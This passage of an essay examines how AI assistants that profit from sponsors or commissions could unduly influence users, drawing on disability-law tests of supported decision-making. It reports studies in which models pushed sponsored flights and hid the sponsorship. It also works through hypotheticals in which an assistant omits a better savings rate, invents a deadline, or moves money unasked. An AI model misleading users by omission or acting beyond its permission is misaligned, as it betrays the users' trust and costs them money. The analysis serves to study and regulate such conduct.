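| Easy ending | One step cuts off access to accounts and hands over the records | ChatGPT users can delete their ad data with one tap | The same for tasks the assistant has taken over |

People often choose an assistant less carefully than Daniel chose his sister. It may come with their phone or be the first to answer on their bank's website. Even a careful user does not choose the business that writes the assistant's instructions, and in the flight experiment the sponsorship was in those instructions. Money also limits the choice. ChatGPT shows ads on its free plan and on its cheap paid plan, Go. Free users can turn the ads off, but then they get fewer messages a day, which would especially burden someone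 who needs to ask the same question four times. The UN Committee says support must cost little or nothing. By analogy, people should not have to pay for ad-free advice.

A total ban on conflicts of interest would be as hard to apply to AI providers as to mothers and sisters, because every provider gains when people use its product more. Texas's rule on alternate supporters for paid services suggests a more practical approach. For example, a company that earns commission on loans could refer questions about loans to a source it does not pay. OpenAI keeps ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics" and gives health, mental health and politics as examples. Personal finance is not among those examples, although it might count as regulated.

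McCarthy and Howard want reasons to start from the person's own outlook, rather than only using it to choose among options that somebody else has already approved. An assistant that considers only its provider's partners fails this test, however well it explains which of them suits the user. Its explanation may also omit the real reason for the recommendation. In another of Maier and colleagues' experiments, the user asked to book a particular airline. When a model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly about seven times in ten. An auditor could look for this by asking the same question with and without the sponsor in the instructions.

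It takes less courage to contradict an assistant than a mother, but if the assistant gives way to every objection, the user can't learn whether an objection was good. Asking for a comparison works better. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent. W3C's draft recommends such tables because they let people with poor short-term memory see each option's advantages and drawbacks without having to remember them. Assistants should show a table by default when they compare products, because the people who most need one may not know to ask. Maier and colleagues do not expect comparisons to solve the problem of payday loans, and think safety training is the only remedy left for it.

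Reconfirmation matters most when an assistant's task grows. A man may start by asking what a bill means, then let the assistant pay it, and a year later not know which payments it makes. If the assistant asked only whether he wanted to continue, he would probably tap yes. It would be better for the assistant to show him what it had decided since he last confirmed, and for its permission to lapse if he did not reply, as Colombian support agreements do after five years. He would need several warnings first, so that he did not lose his electricity because he missed a message.

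Independent review is difficult. On their first attempt, Maier and colleagues found a sponsored rate of 4.7 per cent, when the original results implied about 65, because they had set the word limit too low for the model that graded the answers and it returned blank verdicts. They also could not access two of the four OpenAI models in the original study. A third, GPT-4o, recommended sponsored flights less often than before, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Auditors would therefore have to publish their code and repeat their tests after every update. They would also need some access to real conversations, which normally only the provider has.

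Third parties have even less evidence to judge by. Support staff could meet Amy's husband, but usually nobody else is present when someone talks to an assistant. Relatives should not be able to read a woman's conversations just because she is disabled. Her bank is in a better position because it sees her payments. It could hold an unusual transfer made through an assistant, call her to confirm it, and tell a regulator if many customers using the same provider's assistant had made the same odd purchase. The challenge would then be to the provider, and she would keep the right to make the payment.

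Anyone can close a chat, but some people have little other support. Sharma and colleagues estimated that in about a quarter of conversations with signs of moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Like Simon, who thought his only alternative to Michael was a nursing home, such a user would need help finding other support, as well as a copy of the records so that a person or another assistant could take over.

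### A recommendation about savings

Marta, an invented user, has £8,000 in an account that pays no interest. She lets an assistant see her accounts and move money with her approval. It recommends a savings account at a bank that pays the assistant's provider a commission. It tells her, correctly, that the account is safe, pays 4 per cent and takes five minutes to open. A small label reads "partner offer". Another bank pays 4.5 per cent on the same terms, but the assistant does not mention it. Marta approves the transfer and loses about £40 a year in interest.

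Under the modes-of-influence test, the main issue is whether the assistant deceived or manipulated Marta. Nothing it told her was false, and the label disclosed some kind of connection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes this sort of commercial influence as "not being inaccurate" and argues that accuracy alone is a poor standard for judging a model's answers. A court might call the omission manipulation, but the Committee's definition does not clearly cover it. Craigie quotes a wider list, from the Scottish organisation People First, that includes withholding information and giving unsound advice, especially where there is a conflict of interest.

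The inference test first requires a relationship of trust and confidence, which a court might well find because Marta has trusted the assistant with her accounts. The court would then ask whether the transaction calls for an explanation. A loss of £40 probably does not, since plenty of people keep their savings in an account that pays half a point less than the best one. The result would change if the assistant had put the whole £8,000 into a risky investment with high fees.

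Discursive control gives the clearest answer. The influence was undue because Marta never heard about the other bank's rate and so could not respond to it. It does not matter that the loss is small or that nobody lied.

Changing the facts separates the tests further.

| What the assistant does | Modes of influence | Inference from the situation | Discursive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a slightly better account | Probably not undue | Probably not undue, because the loss is small | Undue |
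| Says falsely that the offer ends tonight | Undue, because it is deception | Probably not undue, for the same reason | Undue |
| Compares several loans fairly, then recommends a very expensive one that pays commission | Probably not undue | Presumed undue unless the provider can explain it | Probably not undue |

A fair discussion may not be enough to protect Marta from the expensive loan. If she trusts the assistant completely, she may see every figure in the comparison and still do what it recommends. Of the three tests, only the inference test catches this. It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the provider, which can find out how the assistant made its choice and what the provider earned, while Marta cannot. As with human supporters, a court could limit the presumption to large transactions that profit the provider. Discursive control would suit the rules for designing the assistant,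 because breaking a design rule need not cancel anyone's contract.

Suppose instead that Marta had told the assistant to manage her savings, and it moved the money without asking. None of the three tests fits well, because she made no decision about this account that anyone could have influenced. By Barclay's standard, the assistant would be acting as a substitute unless her instructions had already settled the choice. If they had, the main question would be whether the assistant followed them, and "get me the best rate" would decide that in her favour.

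### Where an assistant differs from a supporter

People can come to trust an AI assistant without the long history that supporters usually have with the person they help. Sharma and colleagues describe users who told Claude that it knew better than they did, and others who treated it as a partner. Signs that users had actually been misled, or had acted against their own values, were more common in conversations where they deferred to the assistant or were attached to it. English law already presumes influence between doctor and patient, who may barely know each other. An assistant's lack of history with the user is, if anything, a reason for stricter safeguards, since McCarthy and Howard let outsiders defer to a supporter largely because the supporter knows the person best.

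Scale is a more serious difference. One provider can give the same misleading advice to millions of people, whereas Daniel's sister can mislead only Daniel. If half a million users each lost £40, the total would be £20 million. An assistant need not be unusually persuasive to do this. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI was about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. Remedies that depend on one person going to court are of little use, because Marta will not sue over £40. Switching assistants may not help either, since Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion between the five models they tested. A regulator would therefore have to enforce most of the safeguards. This would be easier in one way than supervising families, because a provider can correct a fault for all its users at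 once.

It is also unclear who should pay when an assistant gives bad advice. One company trains the model, another may write its instructions, and a bank may pay the commission. Kohn complains that US laws on support agreements left disabled adults with fewer people to sue. A law that let banks rely safely on an assistant's orders would create the same problem for users unless it also made somebody answerable for those orders. The best candidate is the company that controls the instructions and profits from the result, though these may be two different companies. A legislature could make the responsible company a fiduciary, as Texas does with supporters.

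Most people who use an AI assistant have not asked for a supporter. Software development makes up about 40 per cent of Claude conversations, and a programmer fixing an error does not need to renew permissions or name someone to call. Article 12(4) requires safeguards to be proportionate, so the stricter ones could apply once an assistant gains access to an account or advises on something expensive or hard to reverse.

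Limiting what the provider may do is better than deciding which users need protection, because limits protect everyone without requiring anyone to judge a user's mental capacity. Using a classifier, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and they reasonably say that safety should come first in a crisis. But if a provider used such a classifier to hide risky options from the people it flagged, the provider would be testing their capacity without telling them, and some would lose choices because they had mentioned a diagnosis.

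Disabled people may also object to others adopting their safeguards. Using supported decision-making, an alternative to guardianship, to protect shoppers from advertising could draw attention away from people who are still not allowed to sign a lease. A company could call its product "supported decision-making" while selling ads next to the answers. A government could offer people a chatbot because it costs less than a personal ombudsman. Officials have often told disabled people that decisions made without them were for their own good, so promising that better assistants would benefit everyone does not answer the objection.

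A better reply is to give disabled people a say in which safeguards AI assistants have, pay them for the work, and let them reject a design. They know a good deal about being steered by people who mean well. They may also be at greater risk, since W3C's draft cites research that online fraudsters are more likely to target people with cognitive impairments and older people, and take more money from them than average. W3C invited public comments on the draft, but commenters do not control what happens next.

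The research has the same gap. Salvi and colleagues recruited frequent readers, and Maier and colleagues tested models with no human users, so neither study shows whether a label or a comparison table helps someone with an intellectual disability. A seven-row table might make a choice clear to one person and impossible for another, so people with intellectual disabilities should test it before a provider makes it the default.
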